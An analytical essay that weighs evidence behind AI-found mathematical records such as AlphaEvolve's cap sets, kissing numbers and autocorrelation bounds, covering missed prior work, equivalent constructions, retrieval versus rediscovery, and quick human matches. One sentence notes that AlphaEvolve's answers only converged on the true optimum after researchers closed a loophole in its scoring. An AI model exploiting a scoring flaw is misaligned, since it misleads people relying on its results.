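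Mistakes about earlier results nearly always make a new result look better than it is. If researchers miss a paper, they may underestimate the old record and mistake a tie or a defeat for a new record. The AlphaEvolve team's first report listed only the problems on which the system had beaten the record, where a missed paper matters most. Davis quotes the team as saying it left out the ties "to avoid clutter", and calls this a lame justification. The later paper by Georgiev and colleagues, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, does report ties and failures.

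### Where earlier results hide

The same object often has different names in different fields. A cap set contains no complete line, so the points outside it form what geometers call a blocking set, a set that meets every line. Finding a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, which has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, is therefore the same as finding a blocking set of 6,049. *Maximal line-free sets in 𝔽ₚⁿ* (2023) cites work on blocking sets, codes, the Shannon capacity of hypergraphs and the card game SET, as well as a post on MathOverflow.

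Some records follow from a published result that is stated in a different form. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in 𝔽₃⁹ and 𝔽₃¹¹*, gives 1,082 points as the earlier record for dimension 9. This record comes from a survey of projective geometry, which adds points "at infinity" to ordinary space. The survey lists a 541-point cap, which a standard step doubles to 1,082 points in ordinary nine-dimensional space, so someone searching for 1,082 could easily miss it. The earlier record for dimension 11, 5,504 points, was in a two-page paper in the proceedings of a 2023 conference.

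Other results have not been published. Georgiev and colleagues cite one bound they knew only from private communication. For another problem, their benchmark was a program the mathematician Andrew Sutherland had posted on his web page.

A record may also be easy to beat because hardly anyone has tried. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. In a three-dimensional version, the corridor turns twice, in different planes. Georgiev and colleagues mention only two earlier candidates, both simple shapes, and had to estimate their volumes themselves, at 1.74 and 1.77. AlphaEvolve found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81. This is probably new, but it is weaker evidence of AlphaEvolve's ability than a similar gain on a problem with many competitors would be. The same applies to FunSearch's bin-packing rules, which were for item sizes that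 few people had studied. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025), a survey, says that ordinary computer methods can fill some gaps in the literature "quite easily", and that researchers underuse them.

### What tables of records leave out

For popular problems, somebody usually maintains a table. The University of Lille has a catalogue of matrix-multiplication schemes, and similar tables exist for kissing numbers and for packings. The kissing-number table, for example, lists a proven upper limit of 868 in dimension 11, far above AlphaEvolve's 593. Checking the table is safer than relying on someone's account of it. In one passage, Davis swaps the records for dimension 10, which was 510, and dimension 11, which was 592.

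But a table covers only the question its maintainers had in mind. A table of tensor ranks, for example, leaves out Waksman's 46-multiplication method because that method doesn't work on blocks.

Records can also be too imprecise to compare results. The lists of circle packings that the AlphaEvolve team used give only three decimal places, so they can't show which of two packings is better if the two differ only in the fourth. The team published a packing with shortened coordinates that was good enough to improve the third decimal, and other researchers then refined the later ones.

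Two entries that look different are sometimes the same problem. For example, AlphaEvolve set a record for the area of the smallest triangle formed by 11 points inside a larger triangle. Georgiev and colleagues caution that they considered only equilateral outer triangles, whereas the website with the earlier record allows any outer triangle of the same area. The two problems are equivalent because stretching and slanting the plane can turn any triangle into an equilateral one, and multiplies all areas by the same factor. Any arrangement of points in one triangle therefore gives an equally good arrangement in the other.

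Tables also go out of date. In one problem, the goal is to write N! (the product of all whole numbers up to N) as a product of N factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. For 20 values of N, AlphaEvolve improved on the results in the first version of a paper. Later versions of the paper gave the exact answers, found with integer programming, a standard optimisation method.

| N | First version of the paper | AlphaEvolve | Exact answer |
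| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 56 | 59 | 59 |
| 300 | 88 | 89 | 90 |
| 460 | 135 | 138 | 141 |
| 510 | 152 | 155 | 155 |

AlphaEvolve had found the best possible value in ten of the 20 cases. In the other ten, the next version of the paper reported values that beat its records.

Anyone claiming a record should therefore say which version of the table they used. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, cites specific versions of its sources, including the 11 July 2026 version of the AlphaEvolve problem repository and the December 2025 revision of Ben Green's unpublished list of 100 open problems.

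### Are two constructions the same?

Even with the right table, a new construction may be an old one in different coordinates. The 3 × 3 grid modulo 3 is small enough to work through by hand. Both of these sets are cap sets:

- A = {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)}
- B = {(1,0), (2,1), (2,0), (0,1)}

A is a neat square and B looks scattered. The first step is to compare quantities that a symmetry can't change. The grid has four families of three parallel lines. A symmetry can swap the families, and the lines within a family, but it can't change how many points share a line.

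| Family of lines | Points of A on each line | Points of B on each line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 2 |
| y = 0, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| x + y = 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| x − y = 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 2 |

Sets A and B each have two families with the counts 2, 2, 0 and two with 2, 1, 1, in some order. Equivalent sets must have matching counts, as these do, so A and B may be equivalent. The next step is to look for a symmetry that turns A into B.

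A symmetry of the grid is completely determined by where it sends (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). There are only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to send these to three different points of B. One of them sends (0,0) to (1,0), (1,0) to (2,0) and (0,1) to (2,1). The formula for this symmetry is

(x, y) → (x + y + 1, y).

It sends the remaining point of A, (1,1), to (3,1), which is (0,1) modulo 3. That is the remaining point of B, so A and B are the same construction.

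In higher dimensions, two cap sets of the same size may differ by more than a symmetry. According to *The cap set problem: 41-cap 5-flats* (2022), the 18-point cap sets in dimension 4 fall into 20 classes, and no symmetry turns a member of one class into a member of another. Counting the points in parallel slices of a cap set, as Thackeray does in *The cap set problem: Up to dimension 7* (2022), then becomes more useful. The largest cap sets in dimension 6, which have 112 points, split into slices of 40, 36 and 36 points in some directions, and 22, 45 and 45 in others.

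A computer can quickly count in all 3,280 directions in dimension 8, but there are about 10³⁴ symmetries, far too many to try. A mathematician usually has to work out from the structure of the two sets which symmetry might map one onto the other, and that symmetry is then easy to check.

### FunSearch's 512 points

The 496-point record that FunSearch beat was probably decades old, judging by the records for nearby dimensions. The 236-point record for dimension 7 dates from 1994, and Holden takes the earlier records for dimensions 9 and 10 from a 2012 survey.

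An old record isn't necessarily hard to beat, though. Mathematicians also measure how fast cap sets can grow, by looking for the largest c such that dimension n has a cap set of at least cⁿ points whenever n is large. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) lists only two improvements to the best known value of c between 1970 and 2022, to 2.2101 in 1994 and 2.2174 in 2004, before its own 2.2180. For much of that time, the famous open question was about the upper limit on the size of cap sets, which researchers answered in 2017 with a bound of 2.7552ⁿ. So cap sets were a well-known topic, but there is little sign that people were competing to find larger ones.

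The lack of improvement since FunSearch is better evidence that 512 is hard to beat. Developers of similar systems have used dimension 8 as a test problem, including Chen, Zhou and colleagues in *QUBE* (2024), but Holden still lists 512 as the record in November 2026. FunSearch also raised the record growth rate to 2.2202, beating one that was only a year old. *X-evolve* (2025) describes another code-evolution system, which raised the record to 2.2203 by searching in higher dimensions.

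| Dimension | Earlier record | Record in November 2026 | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 236 | 236 | Calderbank and Fishburn, 1994 |
| 8 | 496 | 512 | FunSearch, 2023 |
| 9 | 1,082 | 1,104 | Holden, 2026 |
| 10 | 2,432 | 2,432 | From the 2012 survey |
| 11 | 5,504 | 5,744 | Holden, 2026 |

Holden also showed that the 512-point set has a close relationship to a much older one, the 112-point cap set in dimension 6 known as Hill's cap. His construction works as follows:

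1. Sort the points of Hill's cap by their last two coordinates. These have nine possible values, (0,0) and four pairs of opposites, such as (1,1) and (2,2). The points that share a value form a slice, described by their first four coordinates. The slice at (0,0) has 16 points, and opposite values have identical slices.
2. Replace the last two coordinates with four new ones. Copy the 16-point slice to the eight positions where exactly one of the new coordinates is not zero.
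3. Copy the slice of the first opposite pair to the eight positions where only the first new coordinate is zero. Do the same for the second pair and the second coordinate, and so on.

The slices of the four pairs together contain (112 − 16)/2 = 48 points, so the new set has 8 × 16 + 8 × 48 = 512 points. It contains no line, because a line in the new set would imply a line in Hill's cap. Holden then gave a symmetry that turns this set into FunSearch's and confirmed the match on all 6,561 points of the space.

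FunSearch's 512-point set was still a new result, even though Hill's cap was classical and Romera-Paredes and colleagues had themselves discussed how their set relates to it. Nobody seems to have written down a 512-point set before 2023, and Holden published his construction almost three years after FunSearch. A specialist could perhaps have found the set decades earlier by playing with Hill's cap in the right way. Georgiev and colleagues similarly report that, in their experience, AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach but would have taken people too much time and effort.

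Understanding the set was also useful. Holden applied the same construction to the 236-point cap set from 1994 and got his 1,104 points in dimension 9, which contain two copies of FunSearch's set as parallel layers. He also used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra to explore ideas and write code.

### When an older result turns up

The clearest case in the AlphaEvolve papers is the uncertainty inequality, where the AlphaEvolve team announced that it had lowered the upper limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Georgiev and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original report, later noted that mathematicians had already lowered the limit to 0.32831 by using a different family of polynomials, an improvement about 120 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves had also announced a limit of 0.3102 in then-unpublished work. When Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search the better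 family of polynomials, it reached 0.3216, which beats the published limit but not the unpublished one. Gideoni and colleagues' limit of 0.3482, found with eight coefficients, was not a record either.

The AlphaEvolve team compared its result with the best value in the 2017 paper whose method it was using. This mistake is easy to make because a paper can't cite later work that improves on it. A search for papers citing the 2017 paper would probably have found the 0.32831.

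In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that this was a misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers containing the solutions, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

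GPT-5's searches were still useful, because even the specialist who maintained the list had missed these papers. A language model that can find a forgotten solution to an Erdős problem could also search for earlier results before a team announces a record. Georgiev and colleagues used a Gemini-based search tool to find a problem for AlphaEvolve, but they don't report using it to check whether their records were new.

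Most of the documented cases concern bounds and constructions, which are easy to compare by a single number, rather than algorithms in the narrow sense. The main exceptions are Kaporin's matrix-multiplication scheme and the older bin-packing methods. Heuristics and fast routines often have no table of known results, so earlier equivalents may well go unnoticed more often.

### Retrieval or rediscovery?

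When a system's result turns out to be already known, the system may have retrieved it from a document or its training data, or rediscovered it through its own search. The difference matters for predicting how well the system would do on a problem nobody has solved, though not for a user who only wants the answer.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on several problems with known answers, which helps to distinguish recalled answers from discovered ones. One was the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits the size of a function's Fourier transform. The Gaussian, or bell curve, reaches that limit, and AlphaEvolve produced it immediately or after one or two rounds. A numerical search would have produced a list of values that roughly trace a bell curve, not the exact formula. The team reasonably concluded that the language model had recognised the problem and recalled the answer.

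The team disguised other problems too. They presented the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, whose best constant is about 1.5675, as a task of choosing two lists of numbers. This time the model did not seem to recognise the problem. Its search reached 1.5080, and in a separate experiment it reached about 1.533 with hints from an earlier paper. For another task, the team said only that the hidden scoring function was related to number theory. AlphaEvolve found that the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying prime numbers, was important, but it scored 0.938, compared with a best known value of about 0.993.

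The best evidence of rediscovery comes from the problem of finding the fewest triangles that a network with a given number of links can have. The team told AlphaEvolve only that it needed 100 lists of numbers. After they closed a loophole in the scoring, its answers converged on the curve that a mathematician had already proved optimal. AlphaEvolve had not been told what the problem was, so it is hard to see how it could have looked up the answer.

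When the problem is not disguised, the evidence is often ambiguous. A Kakeya set in a grid modulo a prime contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. In four dimensions, after simple changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's construction was the same as one in an earlier paper except on a three-dimensional part of the grid. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the paper and regard the result as an impressive find. But the language model may have seen the paper during training, so it could have partly retrieved the construction. Repeating the experiment with a model whose training data ended before the paper came out would have settled the question.

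The prompt can also give away part of the answer. In a related problem, about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions much worse than the best known one. The team then reran the experiment with the achievable size in the prompt, but not how to achieve it. AlphaEvolve immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched the known size. So a system given the record has not rediscovered it entirely on its own, even if nobody showed it the construction.

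An apparent improvement may also hold only in a narrow setting. In the sum-product problem, the goal is to choose N numbers modulo a prime p, with N about √p, so that they have few different sums and few different products. In the known constructions, the larger of these two counts is about N^1.5. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve got slightly below this. Georgiev and colleagues analysed its program and found that the method resembled an old construction by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi, which uses whole numbers with only small prime factors. They concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the sets and would not last as p grew. AlphaEvolve probably came up with the old idea independently. Its smaller count is correct for the primes tested, but it does not improve the general bound.

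## What does it show when people match the result within weeks?

On 14 May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. Eight days later Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, beat one of its new mathematical records by a wide margin. It is tempting to conclude from a case like this that the AI's result was nothing special. The argument has three steps:

1. People matched or beat the result soon after it appeared.
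2. The result was therefore within easy human reach.
3. A result within easy human reach is weak evidence of unusual ability.

People have quickly matched fewer of AlphaEvolve's records than one might expect. They overtook it within days on the problem Gerbicz chose, which concerns sums and differences of sets. On the second autocorrelation inequality, two researchers already had a better answer when Google made its announcement. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the record lasted almost 11 months before other AI systems broke it. Even when people do match a result quickly, conclusions about the AI are less certain, because a quick match can have several causes, and most of them have more to do with the problem.

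### Sums and differences of sets

For a set U of whole numbers that includes 0, we can count the different results of adding every pair of members (including each member to itself), and do the same for subtraction. For U = {0, 1, 3}, there are six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (every whole number from −3 to 3).

Mathematicians want to know how far differences can outnumber sums in very large sets, and they measure this with an exponent θ. It is the largest exponent for which arbitrarily large sets A and B can have about |A + B|^θ differences while |A + B|, the number of sums, stays within a fixed multiple of the size of A. In 2007 Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa proved that any set U gives a lower limit on θ:

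θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 · max(U) + 1).

For {0, 1, 3}, this is 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. A good set has many more differences than sums without containing very large numbers. The best set from 2007 gave 1.14465, and AlphaEvolve's set of 54,265 numbers gives 1.1584. Mathematicians have proved that θ is at most 4/3.

The 2007 construction takes every list of m whole numbers that add up to at most L and turns each list into one number by treating its entries as digits. The place values must be far enough apart that adding two such numbers never causes a carry. A single digit can be as large as L, so each place value is about 2L times the one before.

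Gerbicz noticed that the digits are usually tiny. In the best case from his first search, 80 digits add up to at most 64, so the average digit is below 1. He therefore left out every list with a digit above 5. Any two of the remaining digits add up to at most 10, so base 11 is enough. The 2007 method would have multiplied the place value by about 128 at each digit. His change makes the numbers far smaller and removes few members from the set.

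That first search took less than a second on one processor core and gave 1.162997, already better than AlphaEvolve's value. With 81,411 digits, Gerbicz reached 1.173050, which took about 15 hours to confirm in exact arithmetic. In June, Zheng's *Sums and differences of sets* (2025) showed that the value for Gerbicz's sets approaches a limit of about 1.173077 as the number of digits grows. Zheng used probability theory to estimate the sizes of the sets and a computer to choose the best settings. Gerbicz had predicted that larger sets would add less than 0.0001, and Zheng's gain was 0.000027.

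Both improvements came from people, and neither used AlphaEvolve's set. Gerbicz also searched among sets that AlphaEvolve could hardly have considered if it had to write out each one. His final set has more than 10^43,546 members, and even the one from the one-second search has over 10^40. These are too many to list, so he counted the sums and differences with formulas. He improved on the 2007 value by 0.0284, about twice AlphaEvolve's improvement.

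### The autocorrelation inequalities

If f describes how likely each value of a random number is, its autoconvolution f∗f describes the sum of two such numbers. The second autocorrelation inequality concerns how flat f∗f can be. For functions f that are never negative, the aim is to make the ratio

∫(f∗f)² / (max(f∗f) · ∫(f∗f))

as large as possible. A perfectly flat block would score 1. If f itself is a flat block, f∗f is a triangle and the ratio is only 2/3. Researchers usually search among step functions, which are lists of heights, so the number of steps determines the size of the search space.

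Two papers reported better functions than AlphaEvolve's, found by conventional optimisation: *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality* (Boyer and Li, 2025) and *Further Improvements to the Lower Bound for an Autoconvolution Inequality* (Jaech and Joseph, 2025).

| Date found or published | Found by | Steps | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Matolcsi and Vinuesa | 20 | 0.88922 |
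| November 2024, published June 2025 | Boyer and Li | 575 | 0.901564 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 50 | 0.8962 |
| August 2025 | Jaech and Joseph | 2,399 | 0.94136 |
| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve, second version | 50,000 | 0.9610 |

Six months before Google announced AlphaEvolve's 0.8962, Boyer and Li had already found a function with a higher ratio, in a project that grew out of a call for undergraduate research. They published it within about a month of the announcement, so the publication dates alone wrongly suggest that they were catching up with AlphaEvolve. Their program makes random changes to a function with 23 steps and keeps the improvements. It then splits each step into five, adjusts the heights in the direction that raises the ratio fastest, and repeats the process.

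Boyer and Li also measured how similar the autoconvolutions are, on a scale where 1 means the same shape. Theirs scored 0.996 against the one from 2010 and 0.848 against AlphaEvolve's. This comparison can help show whether a later solution was developed from an earlier one, although similar shapes don't prove it. Boyer and Li say they did not start from the 2010 function either.

Jaech and Joseph published a response to AlphaEvolve's result about three months after it. They started from random step heights and improved them with Adam, a standard optimizer, on one graphics processor through Google's Colab service. The full search typically took under 10 minutes. When they limited the function to 50 steps, the number AlphaEvolve had used, the search reached 0.90331, which beat AlphaEvolve's first result. The 10 minutes exclude the time they spent writing the program and any failed attempts.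 Davis had complained about the same omissions in AlphaEvolve's case.

Jaech and Joseph also tried their method on the first and third autocorrelation inequalities, apparently without success. In the first, f integrates to 1 over an interval of length ½, and the aim is to make the highest point of f∗f as low as possible. They think the search gets trapped by whichever peak is highest early on.

AI systems made the recent progress on the first inequality. AlphaEvolve lowered the record from 1.5098 to 1.5053, and its second version lowered it to 1.50317. ThetaEvolve, another system based on a language model, refined AlphaEvolve's construction to get 1.50314. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) then reported 1.50286, using a system that trains its model while it works on a problem. The paper also reports that the system fell short on the second inequality, reaching 0.959 compared with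 0.961 for AlphaEvolve's second version.

### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

Nobody beat AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres by hand. The next record came in April 2026 from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, download one another's best attempts and discuss them. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents reached 594 spheres and then 604.

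On 8 April one agent submitted an arrangement in which some spheres overlapped slightly. Other agents shrank the overlaps, and one used a standard least-squares method to reduce them to about 10⁻⁵⁰. That agent then found that most inner products between the spheres' positions were very close to whole numbers. It rounded them to exact values, which gave a valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

The organisers had agents extend this result, and the agents reached 600 spheres fairly easily. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all shared a core of 496, which prompted a search in a larger family of exact constructions. The agents had reached 604 by 11 April, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026). Cohn and Li list 604 as the record in a 2026 revision of their table in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (2024).

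The AlphaEvolve team had published its results, so the agents could have started from the 593 spheres, and their solution may not have been independent. However, Bianchi and colleagues say that the decisive submission jumped to a new arrangement instead of gradually repairing an older one.

It is also hard to say how much people contributed. EinsteinArena does not require anyone to disclose who operates an agent. On the second autocorrelation inequality, the site had reached 0.9626 by May 2026. Together AI says a student set an earlier record there by giving Anthropic's Claude suggestions and letting it write the code.

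Mikhail Ganzhinov's kissing number record of 592 in dimension 11 first appeared in a 2022 preprint, and AlphaEvolve later broke it. *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, an October 2025 article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, nevertheless credits Ganzhinov, of Aalto University, with "besting AI in the process". He did so only in the sense that he also held new records in dimensions 10 and 14, while AlphaEvolve had one in dimension 11. His opinion of the problem is more informative. He called the limit in dimension 11 weak and thought it could go "well beyond 600", and six months later it had reached 604.

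### Why a match can come quickly

If people match a result within weeks, they may have been able to find it easily without the AI, but the announcement may also have changed what they could do or were willing to try.

| Explanation | What would favour it | Best example among AlphaEvolve's problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People had neglected the problem | Few serious attempts before the announcement, and a response that cites it | Sums and differences |
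| People learned that a better answer exists | Experts had believed that the old record was the best possible | None of the three main cases |
| People built on the published solution | The new solution starts from the AI's or shares its structure | First autocorrelation inequality |
| Nobody had bothered with a cheap computation | Standard software beats the record in hours from a random start | Second autocorrelation inequality |

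Neglect of the problem explains the sums-and-differences case well. Gerbicz opens his paper with AlphaEvolve's announcement, and he lists no improvement between 2007 and 2025. His trick of limiting the digits needed only mathematics available in 2007, and a one-second search on a single core would have been feasible then too.

As with cap sets, the age of a record is weak evidence of how many people have tried to break it. Cohn and Li improved the kissing numbers in dimensions 17 to 21, where the records dated from 1967, and say that AI played no role in the discoveries. They made room for more spheres with a small change, giving certain vectors an odd number of minus signs instead of an even number. Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026), in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, count new records in seven dimensions in recent years and describe a resurgence of interest in the problem.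 Some of that progress would have happened without AlphaEvolve.

A result that builds on the AI's published solution is easiest to recognise when the researchers say where they started. ThetaEvolve began with AlphaEvolve's function, the Linz mathematicians began with AlphaTensor's scheme for 5 × 5 matrices, and Herrmann and Pallez derived their two-threshold rule from FunSearch's rule. These later results show that the AI's solution left room for improvement, but they aren't evidence that people could have reached it unaided. By contrast, Neri's plain sorting function used ordinary compare-and-swaps and did not build on AlphaDev's work.

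Judging whether people matched a result quickly because it takes little computation requires an estimate of the hours and cost. Jaech and Joseph's 10 minutes on one graphics processor are strong evidence for this explanation, and Boyer and Li's earlier success is even better evidence that no announcement was necessary. A match that took a large team a year would be evidence against the explanation.

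### The value of knowing that a better answer exists

An announcement can help even people who never look at the solution. Suppose a researcher thinks a week's search has a 5% chance of beating a record. At that rate, success would take 20 weeks on average, and most people would choose another problem. If news of a better answer raises that estimate to 50%, the expected time falls to two weeks, even though the researcher's skill and the difficulty of the problem haven't changed.

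AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets fit this picture, since they improved as soon as the prompt gave the achievable size.

News that a record can be beaten is most useful when experts suspect that it can't. They had little reason to suspect that in AlphaEvolve's three cases. Ganzhinov expected that more than 600 spheres were possible in dimension 11, though he said so after AlphaEvolve's result. For sums and differences, the old record of 1.14465 was well below the upper limit of 4/3. For the second autocorrelation inequality, Martin and O'Bryant had conjectured that the exact answer was about 0.88254, but Matolcsi and Vinuesa had already beaten that value in 2010 with a step function of only 20 steps.

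Knowing that 0.8962 was possible also can't explain how Jaech and Joseph reached 0.94136. It may explain why they started, but an announced value gives no direction once a search has passed it.

Cohn and Li's work is a better example of valuable news, since they write that its value lies in showing that the long-standing lattice constructions are not optimal. In 2026 the mathematician Ho combined their technique with a better error-correcting code and raised the number in dimension 19 from 11,692 to 11,948. This does not show that Cohn and Li's result was easy, as the previous record had lasted more than 50 years. Ho had their method and also knew that the old record could be beaten, so we cannot tell from this case how much each helped.

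### How many of AlphaEvolve's records still stand?

Three well-known cases are a poor basis for a general conclusion. People who try to beat a record and fail rarely write a paper about it, so published responses make AlphaEvolve's results look easier to beat than they are. Jaech and Joseph's remark about the first and third inequalities is an exception.

AlphaEvolve tied the record on about 75% of its more than 50 problems, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the remaining 5% or so. Novikov and colleagues say many of the ties are probably already the best possible. The roughly ten improvements are the results that later work could overtake.

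The nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues used to compare search methods probably cover much of that list, and they are a better sample than a collection of papers about beating AlphaEvolve. The original report included improvements on all nine.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Better value | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums and differences ↑ | 1.1584 | 1.173077 | People, starting eight days later |
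| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8962 | 0.9626 | Conventional search before and after, then AI systems |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5053 | 1.50286 | AI systems |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 593 | 604 | AI agents |
| Erdős' minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380924 | 0.380868 | AI systems |
| Circle packing, 26 circles ↑ | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | AI system |
| Distance ratio, 16 points ↓ | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | AI systems, plain sampling and conventional solvers |
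| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.32831 | People, before AlphaEvolve |
| Smallest triangle, 11 points ↑ | 0.0365 | None found | |

Better values than AlphaEvolve's originals are now known for eight of the nine problems. People already had better values for two of these, the second autocorrelation inequality and the uncertainty inequality, before the announcement. AI systems found the better values for four others, including the first autocorrelation inequality, which AlphaEvolve's own second version improved. The sums and differences problem is the only clear case of people overtaking AlphaEvolve within weeks.

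No one has beaten the smallest-triangle record, but sequential sampling matched it to four decimal places for $20. The record may be unbeaten because it is the best possible result, in which case the lack of improvement doesn't show that it was hard to find.

In a second, larger count, Bianchi and colleagues report that by May 2026 agents on EinsteinArena had claimed new records on 11 of 15 problems, mostly ones on which AlphaEvolve had held the best AI result. The four problems they did not improve included the smallest triangle and the 26 circles. However, the organisers chose some problems because they left a lot of room for improvement, so agents would probably improve on a smaller share of AlphaEvolve's results in general.

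At least two of the 11 claims also need qualifying. In the distance ratio problem, the agents' 12.88923 equals the value Gideoni and colleagues published a month before the site opened. In the problem of finding the fewest triangles in a network, mathematicians already know the exact curve, so a better score means only a closer approximation to it.

### Does easy reach mean weak evidence of ability?

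Even if a system is very capable, one would expect many of its records to be overtaken. AlphaEvolve could set new records only where the old ones left room for improvement, and after a first improvement there is often room for another.

Suppose, for illustration, that others soon overtake 90% of the records an ordinary system sets on such problems and 70% of those an exceptional system sets. Seeing one record overtaken then multiplies the odds that the system is ordinary by only about 1.3 (0.9/0.7). The true percentages are unknown, but a quick match is strong evidence that a system is ordinary only if exceptional systems' records are rarely matched so quickly.

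A system's first published value may also be far from its limit. Six months after the announcement, AlphaEvolve raised its result on the second autocorrelation inequality from 0.8962 to 0.9610, well above Jaech and Joseph's value. Part of the gain came from using 50,000 steps instead of 50. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve team expects a larger search budget to raise the score again. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the team also expects better prompts, conventional numerical methods or both to improve many of its records, and says some of the first ones had already been improved this way.

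Even so, if a standard optimizer beats a result in 10 minutes from a random start, the result is poor evidence that the AI can do mathematics beyond the reach of specialists. It can still be evidence of breadth. Gerbicz, Boyer and Li, and Jaech and Joseph each wrote about a single problem, while AlphaEvolve found improvements on about a fifth of more than 50 problems. A system that goes through a long list and finds the records nobody has tried hard to beat is useful, provided that its developers did not need a specialist's help with each one. Outsiders can't judge that without figures for the human time involved.

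A record that survives serious attempts to beat it is better evidence of depth. The 604 spheres in dimension 11 have begun to meet that standard. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to set records in 19 other dimensions, but in late September their paper, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, reported nothing above 604 for dimension 11. They also mention another multi-agent system, the Station, which found exact arrangements of 604 spheres but apparently none of 605. The proven upper limit is 868, so much larger arrangements may still be possible.
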